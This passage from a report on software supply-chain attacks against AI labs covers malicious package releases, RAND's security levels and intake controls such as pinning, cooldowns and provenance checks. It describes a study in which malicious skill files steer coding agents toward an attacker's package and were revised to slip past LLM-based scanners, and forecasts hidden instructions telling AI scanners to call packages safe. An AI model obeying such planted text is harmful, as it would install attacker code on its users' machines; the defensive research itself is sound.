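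A separate program that checked every package's name, source and version before installation closed most of the gap. Such a program applies the same rules however persuasive a package's documentation is. But it would have let through the malicious LiteLLM releases of March and October 2026 in their first minutes, because they had the right name, came from the real PyPI and were not yet on any list of known threats. None of the experiment's 12 scenarios included a malicious release of a genuine package, which is the kind of attack that hit LiteLLM, Axios and TanStack.

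Evidence from real projects also suggests that agents choose versions less carefully than people. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) examined 117,062 dependency changes proposed by agents and human developers. Agents chose a version with an already known vulnerability in 2.46% of cases. On the paper's measure of net security effect, agents' changes scored –98 and humans' changes scored +1,316. These scores appear to be totals, so they partly reflect how many changes each group made, but the negative score means the agents' changes did more harm than good on this measure.

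### Steering an agent towards a chosen package

An attacker may be able to cause a model to make a mistake rather than wait for one. Many coding agents can load "skills", text files that describe how to do a certain kind of work and which tools to prefer. Developers share these files, and an agent follows them in every later task. In *Trust Me, Import This*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a malicious skill could make a model choose an attacker's package, an attack they call dependency steering.

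The researchers added text to a harmless skill so that it favoured a package they had chosen, and used an automatic search to make the text more effective. They then gave five open-weight models ordinary programming tasks and counted how often the package appeared in the code or installation commands. With their best method, the package appeared in 21% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of task. With a simple recommendation in the skill, it appeared in 2% to 88%.

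Larger models were not safer. The largest, a coding model with 32 billion parameters, chose the package in at least 62% of the tasks of every type, while the smallest chose it in at most 37% of the tasks of any type. A model that follows instructions well may also follow malicious ones. Skills the researchers developed for one model often worked on others.

Of three existing tools that scan a skill's text for suspicious patterns, two found nothing and one reported a low risk. Of four that use a language model or another trained classifier, only one flagged the skills as malicious. A sandbox, which runs a skill in an isolated environment and monitors its behaviour, flagged all of them. Liu and colleagues then used the explanations from the two successful tools to revise a skill for one of the models. The first of these tools no longer flagged the revised skill, and the sandbox lowered its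 verdict from "malicious" to "suspicious", but the skill's success rate fell from 90% to 66%.

The highest success rates came from a search that aimed only at effectiveness and ignored how suspicious the text looked. The attack still worked when the researchers used simple disguises for the package's name in the skill, but it failed completely when they removed the name or obscured it heavily. A person who looks up every unfamiliar package in a new skill would therefore have a good chance of noticing the attack, although the researchers didn't test this.

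Liu and colleagues also did not measure whether anybody would take the dangerous step of installing the package after a model wrote its name, and they tested no commercial agents. A check at installation could still refuse the package, whatever text led the agent to choose it. The 100% success rate shows how easily some models follow a shared file, but real attacks would succeed less often.

### How attackers use AI

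AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* reports that many malicious packages used to give themselves away through broken language, thin documentation or code copied from earlier attacks. Attackers can now use generative AI to surround a backdoor with thousands of lines of sensible, well-commented code, convincing documentation and a plausible project history. AWS bases this on what its security teams have seen in recent malicious packages. Amazon presented the findings on 29 July 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Amazon Links North Korea to Open Source Software Attacks*.

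AI also makes it easy to write every copy of the malware differently. This would weaken any scanner that succeeds partly because many attacks are near-copies of earlier ones. However, AWS does not report how many malicious packages attackers wrote with AI, or how many more got past scanners as a result. Its researchers see a great many packages, but the company also sells security products. A flood of packages on RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language, in May 2026 adds little to this evidence because AI agents' role in it is disputed.

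AWS also reports that attackers increasingly split an attack between several packages, a change that doesn't depend on AI. One package contains encrypted data that looks like a configuration file, another contains the code to decrypt it, and a third, often published later, runs the result. Most of the scanners described here judge one package at a time, so they can miss such an attack because each package looks harmless by itself.

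Running a package in a sandbox doesn't always reveal that it is malicious either. Some malware first looks for signs of a real developer's computer, such as a plausible user name or a history of local files, and does nothing if they are missing. The North Korean group behind the Axios attack had earlier planted a file in a small npm package, and the file ran its malicious code only when it received a particular input. Human reviewers can miss an attack too, as they did with XZ Utils.

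AWS also warns that attackers are now writing malware designed to get approval from AI reviewers. It expects more packages to contain hidden instructions, for example in comments or documentation, that tell an AI scanner to skip a file or call the package safe. This is mostly a forecast, and AWS gives no example of a package that fooled a scanner this way. But coding agents already follow bad instructions in a project's documentation, and a language model that scans a package has to read text the attacker wrote.

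A lab that uses such a model should therefore let it flag packages but not approve them by itself. The lab should also deny the scanner access to credentials, which LiteLLM failed to do with Trivy.

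## How security experts rate the threat and the protection it calls for

Attacks by capable states rarely become public, so lists of known incidents contain little information about them. To learn more, RAND, an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) about how attackers could steal a model's weights and what would stop them. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in security, and another four had worked at such companies. The others were six government security specialists, six prominent people from the security industry and two experts on insider threats.

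### Scores for 38 ways to steal a model

RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from cracking passwords to a military takeover. A method made the list if RAND found evidence of its use in a real attack, or if enough experts said attackers already used it or probably would. RAND then rated how well each method would work for five classes of attacker, which it calls operational capacity (OC) categories.

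| Class | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | 1 | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Lone professional | 1 | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicate | 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state agency, ordinary operation | 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | Most capable states, top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

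OC3 also includes insiders, such as a disgruntled researcher, who have much less money and expertise than a crime syndicate but already have access. TeamPCP, the group behind the March 2026 attack on LiteLLM, probably belongs in OC3. The years of preparation behind the XZ Utils backdoor suggest OC4, though nobody knows how large that operation was. One person could have carried out the torchtriton attack, since anyone could register the name for free.

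The scores run from 1 (up to a 20% chance of success) to 5 (more than 80%), in steps of 20 percentage points. The table gives RAND's scores for four supply-chain methods and three other methods for comparison.

| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services and equipment the organisation uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Outside code and infrastructure built into its own code | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
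| Suppliers with access to its information | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Deliberate compromise of the machine-learning supply chain | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Social engineering (tricking employees) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Getting a spy hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Three of the supply-chain methods have the same scores. The chance of success rises most between a lone professional (20–40%) and a crime syndicate (60–80%). For an ordinary state operation, only nine of the 38 methods get the top score, and three of those nine are supply-chain attacks. Amateurs and lone professionals would have a better chance of success by tricking an employee.

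RAND thinks that corrupting machine-learning software may take less expertise in finding security flaws than other supply-chain attacks do, but more expertise in machine learning. The flaws may be easier to find because the field moves fast and relies on components that nobody has audited. RAND's examples include torchtriton and shared notebooks that contained malicious code.

RAND counts an attack as successful if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even if several steps remain. A score of 5 therefore does not mean that a state would have an 80% chance of getting them. Suppose a malicious package has a 90% chance of giving the attacker a useful foothold, and the attacker then has a 30% chance of reaching the weights and a 20% chance of getting them out unnoticed. The chance of the whole theft is about 5%.

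The scores are also for an average technology company with only basic security, so they probably overstate the chance of success against a well-defended lab. But each score covers only one attempt. If a lone professional has a 30% chance of success, five independent attempts would give about an 83% chance that at least one succeeds.

RAND gives lower scores to suppliers with access to information because it was rating theft of the weights, and a company that produces training data, such as Mercor, usually can't help an attacker reach those. The Mercor breach would look much more serious in a study of research secrets.

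### Software rules at each security level

RAND also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop the attacker class with the same number. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. The table shows the main rules for outside software and the deadlines for installing updates.

| Level | Rule for outside software | Update deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Check the reputation of important software before adopting it | 2 weeks, or a month in difficult cases |
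| SL2 | Have the security team review all new vendors and suppliers | Security updates: 7 days on personal devices, 21 on production systems |
| SL3 | Keep an inventory of all installed software, and use only suppliers as secure as the lab if they could reach sensitive material | Critical security updates: 2 days on personal devices, 7 on production systems |
| SL4 | Allow only trusted applications on devices with access, and require SLSA Level 3 for all software | As SL3 |
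| SL5 | Use only software built in-house or by, or on the advice of, an extremely reliable source | As SL3 |

The SL1 check covers whether trusted organisations already use the software and whether a more reputable alternative exists. This helps against lookalike packages but would not have helped much against the attacks on XZ Utils, Axios or LiteLLM, because all three were widely used and respected before attackers hijacked them.

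SL2 requires suppliers to meet the lab's security standards. That works for a company that sells a service and can answer a questionnaire, but many open-source packages come from volunteers who have no contract with the lab and may not know it uses their code.

The SL3 rule on suppliers applies to any supplier whose employees, code or services could access sensitive material. A Python package running on a researcher's laptop can often access such material, but few volunteer projects could match a lab's security. For just the 39 common libraries that Ding and Stevens studied, the lab would have to be satisfied with the security of 128 accounts. A lab that took the rule literally would have to drop most open-source software or take responsibility for the code.

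Even the SL3 inventory is a big job. Sella Nevo, first author of the RAND study, says in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* that the owner of a computing system has never heard of around 98% of its components. The figure covers physical and conceptual components as well as software, and is probably best read as "nearly all".

RAND has tighter rules for code that accesses the weights. From SL3 up, this code should use as little outside software as possible, and only software that is well established and highly trusted. No third-party service may have access to the weights. RAND notes that popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work currently need full access to the weights, so researchers couldn't use them as they normally do.

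At SL4, an application needs a thorough security review before it goes on the allowlist, unless the lab has an important business need for the application. That exception could become very broad. RAND expects popular machine-learning platforms to fail a strict review because they have so many dependencies, and a lab can hardly train models without such a platform. The lab would have to put a great deal of work into securing one, build its own, or use the exception for some of its riskiest software.

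The other SL4 rule, SLSA Level 3 for all software, would exclude many packages that labs use today. Version 0.29.0 of vLLM, for example, came without a provenance attestation. RAND also warns that a package can meet the standard while its dependencies don't, so the lab has to check the whole dependency tree separately. RAND calls SLSA helpful but "far from a guarantee", and the malicious TanStack packages released later had valid attestations.

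RAND words the SL5 rule in two ways. Its summary table lists "strong limitations on software providers", explained as software "only developed internally or by an extremely reliable source". The detailed appendix also accepts software that such a source recommends. Under the appendix's version, a lab could use a PyTorch release that a national security agency had examined and recommended. The summary's version would allow PyTorch only if its own developers counted as extremely reliable.

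Neither version defines "extremely reliable", though RAND gives the national security community as an example. The rule also doesn't specify which machines it covers. RAND lists it under the security of the network and of sensitive assets other than weights, so it seems to apply to researchers' ordinary computers as well as the servers that hold the weights. RAND says no organisation can currently achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably require government help.

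RAND's supply-chain rules don't include a minimum release age at any level. OpenAI says this setting would have kept the TanStack malware off its employees' devices. It can coexist with RAND's short update deadlines if security fixes are exempt from the wait. Without that exemption, a lab that waited three days before installing anything would miss the two-day SL3 deadline every time.

RAND doesn't expect these rules to stop every malicious package. It also asks for independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. SL3 requires two layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight. An attacker who gets code onto a laptop at an SL4 lab should therefore still face other barriers.

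### What the experts disagreed about

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, and argued over details of SL3. They disagreed sharply about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 was enough to stop every attacker, including the most capable states. Others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by such a state.

If SL3 is enough, a lab has little reason to give up convenient open-source tools. If nothing can stop the top states, the SL5 limits on suppliers would be expensive and still fail against them, although they might stop weaker attackers. The limits make most sense if a top state can be stopped, but only with extreme measures.

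The most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that would hurt productivity, collaboration or a company's culture. Experts differed widely on how burdensome these measures would be and whether labs needed them. RAND doesn't say how individual experts felt about the software rules, but they could easily disagree about a strict allowlist. A researcher who waits a week for a package may abandon the experiment, and a lab that is slower than its competitors may lose more than it would from a theft.

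Supply-chain attacks were also among the topics on which experts' estimates varied most. Most of the experts agreed that the feasibility of attacks specific to AI, including deliberate compromise of machine-learning software, was very uncertain. RAND's table doesn't show this disagreement or uncertainty, because RAND published a single score for each attacker class, without a range.

RAND found that experts agreed more on which measures belong at each security level than on which measures contribute most to protection. This makes it harder for a lab with a limited budget to decide whether to spend more on reviewing packages or on isolating the weights.

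### How far to trust the scores

Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. Their knowledge of these attacks partly makes up for the bias towards noisy attacks in lists of known incidents. However, outsiders can't check what the experts know, and people who spend their careers studying secret attacks may overestimate how common they are.

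The way RAND collected the scores also limits their precision. Experts first gave estimates, then commented on RAND's tentative scores, and some discussed them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the 38 methods, so a score may rest on a few opinions. People who see a tentative number tend to stay close to it. RAND describes the results as a rough "center of mass" of opinion rather than mathematical averages. A difference between 4 and 5 therefore means little, but the gap between 1 for an amateur and 5 for a state is probably real.

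Some of the scores already look out of date. RAND gave distillation a 2 for ordinary state operations and a 3 for the most capable states. Two years later, US agencies reported that six companies based in China had used it on a large scale against leading American models. I would be surprised if a panel gave the same scores today, although the reports don't prove them wrong, since the companies may have copied only some of the models' abilities.

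 RAND had itself marked distillation, along with the other AI-specific attacks, as a method that could change very quickly.

AI may also be making attackers more capable. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for a national programme to reach that level, Nevo expects AI models to increasingly empower adversaries with few resources. If AI made a lone professional as effective as a ten-person syndicate, the score for planting malicious code would rise from 2 to 4, raising the chance of success from roughly 30% to 70%.

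The 2026 attacks are only a weak test of RAND's scores. Malicious code ran at OpenAI and Mistral, which fits RAND's view that crime groups can use this route. But those attackers spread malware as widely as they could, while RAND rated operations aimed at one target.

The security levels have had even less testing than the scores. Nobody has shown that a lab with all the SL3 measures would stop a crime syndicate, and RAND says the levels are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. Labs could produce better evidence by hiring skilled attackers to try to get a harmless test package onto protected machines, then publishing how far the package got. RAND already calls for elite outside teams to test a lab's defences from SL3 upwards.

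### Protecting research secrets

RAND's 2024 study covered only model weights. A second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), applies the same approach to the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. These are valuable because they save so much computing power. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months.

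The report lists 44 ways to steal such insights and defines five insight security levels. The first two are mostly ordinary good practice. Level 3 adds supply-chain checks, formal data classification and network separation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a normal company could probably still manage that level. At levels 4 and 5, a lab would also have to divide its supply chain into compartments, restrict researchers' travel and communication, and perhaps get government help.

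Malicious packages are arguably a more direct threat to insights than to model weights. The weights can stay on a few guarded servers, but insights are in source code, documents and messages on many researchers' computers, where people also most often try out new software. Limiting outgoing traffic also does little to protect insights.

Packages are only one of many ways insights can leak. The study's participants rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for every class of attacker, and an employee can give away a secret in a casual conversation. A lab that spent its whole security budget on checking software would leave these easier routes open.

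### The draft standard for SL5

In March 2026, the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, published *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of what SL5 would require. The draft's goal is for labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and special chips, so later versions will add more.

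The draft is clearer than RAND about where strict software rules apply. It puts the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated areas within a network with no outside connection. Inside an enclave, only approved software may run, and all code must be tested and cryptographically signed first. Researchers can't write and run code interactively there, as they usually would in notebooks. Elsewhere on the network, experiments may run code that no human has fully reviewed, but only in confined environments with few privileges.

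This means a lab could keep much of its freedom to experiment without giving every new package access to the weights. However, research that needs direct access to the weights, such as studying a model's internal workings, would become much slower.

The draft calls for labs to rebuild critical components themselves when the supply-chain risk is unacceptable, and to keep the source code, build scripts and tests needed to maintain them. Each lab decides which components are critical. The draft has no general rule like RAND's, which requires all software to come from inside the lab or from an extremely reliable source.

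Most of the draft's supplier rules seem written for hardware companies. They call for screening outside developers and for contracts that pass security requirements down to subcontractors. A chip manufacturer can agree to these terms, but a volunteer who maintains a Python library has signed no contract and is unlikely to accept a background check from an AI lab.

The draft also recommends using several suppliers for critical components where possible. Whether this improves security depends on how the components fit together. The draft requires two encryption devices from different manufacturers on each link between sites, one after the other, so an attacker has to defeat both to read the traffic. If each device independently has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor, the chance that both do is 0.01%. But for ordinary software dependencies, more suppliers usually means more risk, because malicious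 code in any one package can compromise the program. If two packages each independently have a 1% chance of containing a backdoor, the chance that at least one does is about 2%.

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires labs to hold outside data, including code, in a separate staging area until it passes screening. They warn that attackers may design code to fool the language models that review it, and they say the best available defences are inadequate against sophisticated adversaries. They still require screening, but they also ask labs to fund research into better methods.

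### What the labs have promised

The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) and agencies from seven other countries, including the US National Security Agency, published guidance on AI supply chains. They warn that any component, including software and third-party services, may contain vulnerabilities.

The labs' own commitments are harder to compare with RAND's levels. In 2024, RAND noted that AI companies' voluntary safety frameworks often named the kinds of attacker a model should be safe from but did not yet include concrete security plans. Anthropic's 2025 ASL-3 protections cover supply-chain attacks but not attacks by states that specifically target the company, so their goal is closer to RAND's SL3 than to SL4.

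OpenAI's most concrete promises concern the package checks it began introducing after the Axios incident. These checks control when a package may enter and what evidence must come with it, but they don't restrict who may write the package, which RAND's SL5 would do.

Security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI, and a former security leader from Google DeepMind, contributed to the SL5 draft. Thiergart and colleagues say that contributors don't necessarily endorse the document, so their involvement doesn't commit any of the three companies to following it.

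## Which intake controls would have stopped the recorded attacks

The package checks that OpenAI promised are intake controls, meaning rules about which packages and versions are allowed onto a company's machines. Investigators have published the methods and approximate times of the six attacks on packages that AI developers use, so each control can be compared with what the attackers did.

### Pinning with hashes

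If a lab pins every dependency to an exact version and hash, it gets the same files on every install, whatever attackers have uploaded since. Such a lab would have avoided the malicious versions of LiteLLM, Axios and TanStack unless it updated its pins while those versions were available. According to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a summary on the Korean PyTorch forum, the October attack affected people who installed LiteLLM from PyPI without a fixed version between 11:39 and 13:23 UTC.

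A lab must eventually update its pinned dependencies, and pinning does not check the new versions. It helps against short-lived malware mainly by making updates less frequent. A project that updates every 30 days, at a random time, has about a 0.24% chance of updating during the hour and 43 minutes that the October release was on PyPI. If 100 projects update independently on that schedule, the chance that at least one installs the release is about 21%, compared with 51% for 100 researchers who each do an unpinned install every ten days. The XZ Utils backdoor was available for about five weeks, so anyone who updated an affected Linux system every 30 days would have received it.

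The list needs to include each file's hash as well as its version number, because a version tag can be moved to different code, as happened to projects that relied on Trivy's tags. But a hash only confirms that a file hasn't changed since somebody made the list. If that person recorded the hash of a malicious release, the installer will keep accepting that release.

Many projects pin only their direct dependencies. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) simulated which versions a large sample of npm packages and GitHub projects would have installed at different times over a year. In projects with 498 or more direct and transitive dependencies, pinning only the direct ones gave no protection against malicious updates and could increase exposure to them. About 26% of the GitHub projects were that large. The transitive dependencies still accept new versions automatically. Pinning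 can also add packages to the tree, because exact requirements are more likely to conflict, and npm can install several versions of the same package when they do.

A lock file avoids this by recording the exact version of every package in the tree, and pip's hash-checking mode has a similar effect. But npm uses only the lock file of the project someone is building, so a package can't pass its own locked versions on to its users. New versions can also come in whenever a developer regenerates the file. He et al. estimated that pinning dependencies inside 100 carefully chosen npm packages would reduce the average spread of a malicious update by nearly 30%. The reduction would be up to 75% if npm let packages pass on their whole pinned trees, a change that a single lab can't make.

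### A seven-day wait

An installer with a minimum release age of seven days picks the newest version that is at least a week old. A malicious release gets through only if it is still available after that week. Datadog Security Labs notes that npm has had such a setting since February 2026, and the Python installers pip and uv have one too.

The first malicious version of Axios appeared at 00:21 UTC on 31 March. A lab that waited seven days before installing new versions couldn't have installed it until 00:21 on 7 April, nearly seven days after npm removed it. The same lab couldn't have installed the October version of LiteLLM until 28 October, a week after PyPI blocked it. It's unclear whether the March versions of LiteLLM were available for 40 minutes or a few hours, but a seven-day wait would have prevented their installation in either case.

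A much shorter wait would also have worked against these releases. Datadog recommends a week, or at least a day, and ReversingLabs quotes Vishal Agarwal's estimate that 12 hours would have blocked most of the damage from the Axios attack. But the fake torchtriton package appeared around 25 December 2022 and PyTorch's team learned of it on 30 December, so a three-day wait would have ended about two days too early. A seven-day wait would have lasted until around 1 January, after the team had found the package. Even with that longer wait, researchers who wanted nightly builds would have had to exempt them, and a careless exemption could have let the fake package in too.

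A seven-day wait before installing XZ Utils 5.6.0 would have ended about four weeks before Andres Freund found the backdoor, and even a 30-day wait would have ended a few days too early.

The waiting period also has to cover everything the lab installs. In the Axios attack, the malicious code was in a transitive dependency, so a wait that applied only to direct dependencies would have worked only if it blocked Axios itself. A wait set in pip doesn't apply to container images, and in October LiteLLM's official "latest" image was malicious too. Trivy is also hard to cover, as *Dependency cooldowns* points out, because the attackers overwrote existing version tags. Dependabot's wait for components of GitHub build pipelines counts from the date of the tagged code change, so code written 100 days ago but released yesterday passes a seven-day wait.

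Few projects adopted a waiting period for updates when they had to turn it on themselves. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot. By the end of April 2026, only 135 (9%) had adopted its waiting period, although none of those had abandoned it completely. Seven days was the most common choice, at 64% of the general delays. Of the 75 projects that adopted it purely for security, 43 did so after a warning from an automatic configuration checker. Dependabot later made three days the default, so this change will probably protect more projects than further advice would have.

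### Who finds the malware if everyone waits

In 2025, William Woodruff made an influential case for dependency cooldowns, which delay the adoption of new package releases. He examined ten supply-chain attacks and found that eight had a window of less than a week. Willison's *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* quotes Woodruff's view that cooldowns are "empirically effective". In a forum discussion with the same title, a commenter asked whether cooldowns would become less effective if everyone used them. Another replied that most security vendors claim to detect malicious packages before there is evidence of harm on users' machines.

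Some of the recorded attacks support that reply. A StepSecurity researcher reported the TanStack packages about 20 minutes after they appeared, and devtake adds that the security company Socket phoned the maintainers around the same time. An Upwind researcher reported the October LiteLLM release after 26 minutes. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) came out two hours after the upload, by which time PyPI had blocked the package. Security companies do examine some new releases quickly, though Upwind may have found the malware on a customer's machine rather than by scanning PyPI.

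But ordinary use exposed the March LiteLLM attack and the XZ backdoor, and those discoveries might have taken longer if everyone had waited.

Suppose scanners find 80% of malicious releases within seven days, and people who install at once find half of the rest. Then 10% are still undiscovered when the wait ends. If nobody installs early, this rises to 20%, but the wait still keeps out four-fifths of malicious releases. Security companies could find some of the remaining 20% by installing new versions on test machines. A lab that waits seven days also benefits from everyone who uses Dependabot's three-day default, because they install the same release four days earlier.

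Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a Strategy* objects that waiting doesn't identify malicious behaviour, and recommends waiting only as a fallback. Sonatype sells a product that inspects releases. The objection is correct, but a lab can also scan a new version during the wait, when a slow or uncertain result doesn't delay anyone's work.

### When a fix is urgent

Waiting seven days is dangerous if the new version fixes a flaw that attackers are already using. *Attackers weaponise public research within minutes* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, attackers exploited 91% of vulnerabilities with public proof-of-concept code (code that demonstrates the flaw) within 48 hours. The fastest attack began 35 minutes after the code was published. Rapid7, another security company, found that the median time from a vulnerability's publication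 to its inclusion in the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities fell from 8.5 days to 5.0, which is shorter than the seven-day wait.

*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) gives less alarming numbers. VulnCheck, the company behind the analysis, keeps its own list of exploited vulnerabilities, and the median time from publication to listing fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. This list differs a lot from the government's. Attackers tried 61 of VulnCheck's listed vulnerabilities on its decoy machines, but only 12 of those were also on the government's list. Most vulnerabilities never appear on either. VulnCheck's data had only 1.4% as many newly exploited vulnerabilities as newly published ones, so CrowdStrike's 91% can't apply to vulnerabilities in general.

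So far, AI has more clearly increased the number of known flaws than the share that attackers exploit. Garrity found confirmed exploitation of 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities discovered with AI (1.3%), about the same rate as for other vulnerabilities. But AI can shorten the time needed to prepare an attack. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents could find an exploit from a rough idea of the flaw, well before the public patch. Blake (2026), in *AI Exploitation Window Now Under 24 Hours, Microsoft Finds*, reports that Microsoft now puts the median time from discovering a vulnerability to having a usable attack at under 24 hours.

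Garrity's data ends in June, and some later attacks were very fast. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), a post from the investment firm a16z, describes one person using a few hundred AI agents to attack print-management servers through two flaws disclosed four days earlier. The security company GreyNoise counted 395 compromised organisations. An organisation that waited seven days before installing every update would not yet have installed a fix.

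Attackers sometimes exploit flaws before a patch exists. Moses, Amazon's security chief, reports an attempt to exploit flaws in PHP, a language used by many websites, on 17 October 2026, four days before the flaws were publicly disclosed. In 2018, exploitation began an average of 63 days after a patch, according to a Google estimate cited in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* estimates that it now begins an average of seven days before the patch. No update policy helps during that week, but once a patch exists, delaying it leaves a machine open to attackers who are already active.

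Security updates therefore need an exception, like the one in Dependabot. An exception also makes it easier to meet short deadlines, such as the US government's recent guidance to patch the most dangerous flaws within three days.

Dependabot recognises security updates from published advisories, but developers sometimes release a fix before they disclose the flaw. If a fix comes out on Monday and the advisory on Friday, a lab that installs updates daily gets the fix four days before most attackers hear of the flaw. A lab with a seven-day wait gets it on Friday at the earliest, when Dependabot can recognise it as a security update. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026), which covers Maven, a system for Java packages, found that projects usually miss this head start because they adopt fixes through their routine updates. The few projects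 that used Dependabot's ordinary version updates were fastest.

*Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that organisations take a median of 87 days to patch vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. An extra seven days would matter little to an organisation that slow, but it would more than quadruple the delay for a lab that normally patches in two days.

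The danger also depends on the machine, since attackers can reach a public web server much more easily than a maths library inside a training job with no outside connection. Website content-management systems accounted for a third of the exploited flaws in Garrity's data, but 28 were in AI products, including gateways and tools for building models. A lab could use a short wait for exposed services and a longer one for research machines. It should also limit each exception to one version and require someone other than the package's maintainer to confirm the flaw, since an attacker who controls a package could describe a malicious release as a security fix.

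### Install scripts and private mirrors

Blocking install scripts would have stopped the malicious Axios release, because its planted dependency ran during installation. It would probably have stopped the TanStack npm packages too. It would not have stopped torchtriton or the Python version of mistralai, which ran their malicious code on import, or XZ Utils, whose backdoor was in a compiled library. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) reports that two files in the October release run whenever Python starts, so neither needed an install script.

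Even in npm, switching off scripts did not stop packages fetched directly from a Git repository from running code during installation. They could still do so by changing which program npm used as Git, according to GitHub's *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available* (2026). GitHub added a flag to refuse such packages, but initially left them allowed so that existing projects would keep working.

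A private mirror is a company's own server for the packages it uses. The lab sets its installers to use the mirror and blocks direct connections to the public registries. A mirror that copies any package on request will also pass on malicious releases, but the lab can use the mirror to apply a waiting period, hash checks and scanning in one place. These controls then cover even laptops with the wrong settings, such as the two OpenAI devices that the TanStack worm reached, as long as the laptops can't bypass the mirror, for example from a home network.

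A mirror also lets a lab react faster than the registry. In the Axios attack, a lab could have deleted the malicious release from its mirror at the first warning, without waiting for npm, and checked the mirror's logs to see who had installed it. Protection against dependency confusion depends mainly on which source the mirror uses for each package name. A mirror that combined PyTorch's site with PyPI and picked the highest version could have supplied the fake torchtriton.

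Cloudsmith, which sells private registries, warns that scanning a package only when it first enters the mirror is not enough. The earlier Shai-Hulud worm infected packages that had real users and long publishing histories and would have passed an initial scan, so every new version needs its own check. ActiveState, which sells a curated catalogue of packages, recommends verifying a version's provenance and build before admitting it, but also advises customers to wait seven days where they can and at least 12 hours where they can't.

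### What provenance proves

According to Datadog Security Labs, trusted publishing ties a package to a build pipeline that the project registered in advance. A lab can then check the package's attestation to see whether the expected pipeline built it from the expected source repository.

Checking attestations can stop an attacker who uploads a package without using the official pipeline, as the LiteLLM attacker did in March. But it works only if the project normally publishes attestations and the lab refuses packages without them. When many projects publish none, a missing attestation doesn't stand out.

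The malicious TanStack packages passed this check. But SLSA (2026) disputes reports that their attestations were at Build Level 3, because npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and a signed record of the build. Level 3 also requires the build system to protect the cache and to stop builds from altering each other's environments or reaching the signing key. The TanStack attack violated all three of these requirements, so a build system that met Level 3 would have prevented the cache poisoning.

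RAND's SL4 rule requires SLSA Level 3 for all software. A lab that checked whether the build system met Level 3 would have rejected the TanStack packages, but a lab that checked only for a valid signature would have accepted them. Even at Level 3, an attestation doesn't show that the source code is safe.

According to SLSA, the two jobs that published the malicious TanStack packages failed because the project's tests detected a problem. By then, the attacker's code had already used the stolen token. An alert whenever a failed job publishes a package could have shortened the attack by hours, but ordinary tools for verifying provenance don't check whether the job succeeded.

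Rebuilding packages from their public source on a separate, clean system would have given much stronger protection, because it would have left out at least part of what each of four attacks needed. LiteLLM's source on GitHub was unchanged in March, the TanStack attacker used a poisoned cache, and the October LiteLLM release came from a lookalike repository. For XZ Utils, the public repository lacked the instructions for unpacking the backdoor. A clean rebuild would not protect against an attacker who puts the complete malicious code in the public source, and rebuilding every GPU package would be a lot of work.

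Trusted publishing also failed on 1 June 2026, when an attacker who had taken over a maintainer's account published more than 30 malicious npm packages from Red Hat, a large open-source software company. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* reports that the attacker put a fake release job on temporary branches (separate copies of the code within the same repository), and npm accepted the packages with valid provenance. The protection on the main branch did not stop the attack. Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* recommends an optional npm setting that, together with rules on GitHub, allows publishing only from an approved branch.

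*npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) describes how npm identified a project by its repository's name instead of its permanent ID. If a project abandoned a name that others could register, the new owner could potentially publish the project's packages without stealing any credentials. Bloom Security found more than 1,500 vulnerable packages with over 10 million downloads in total. GitHub released a fix on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom reported the flaw.

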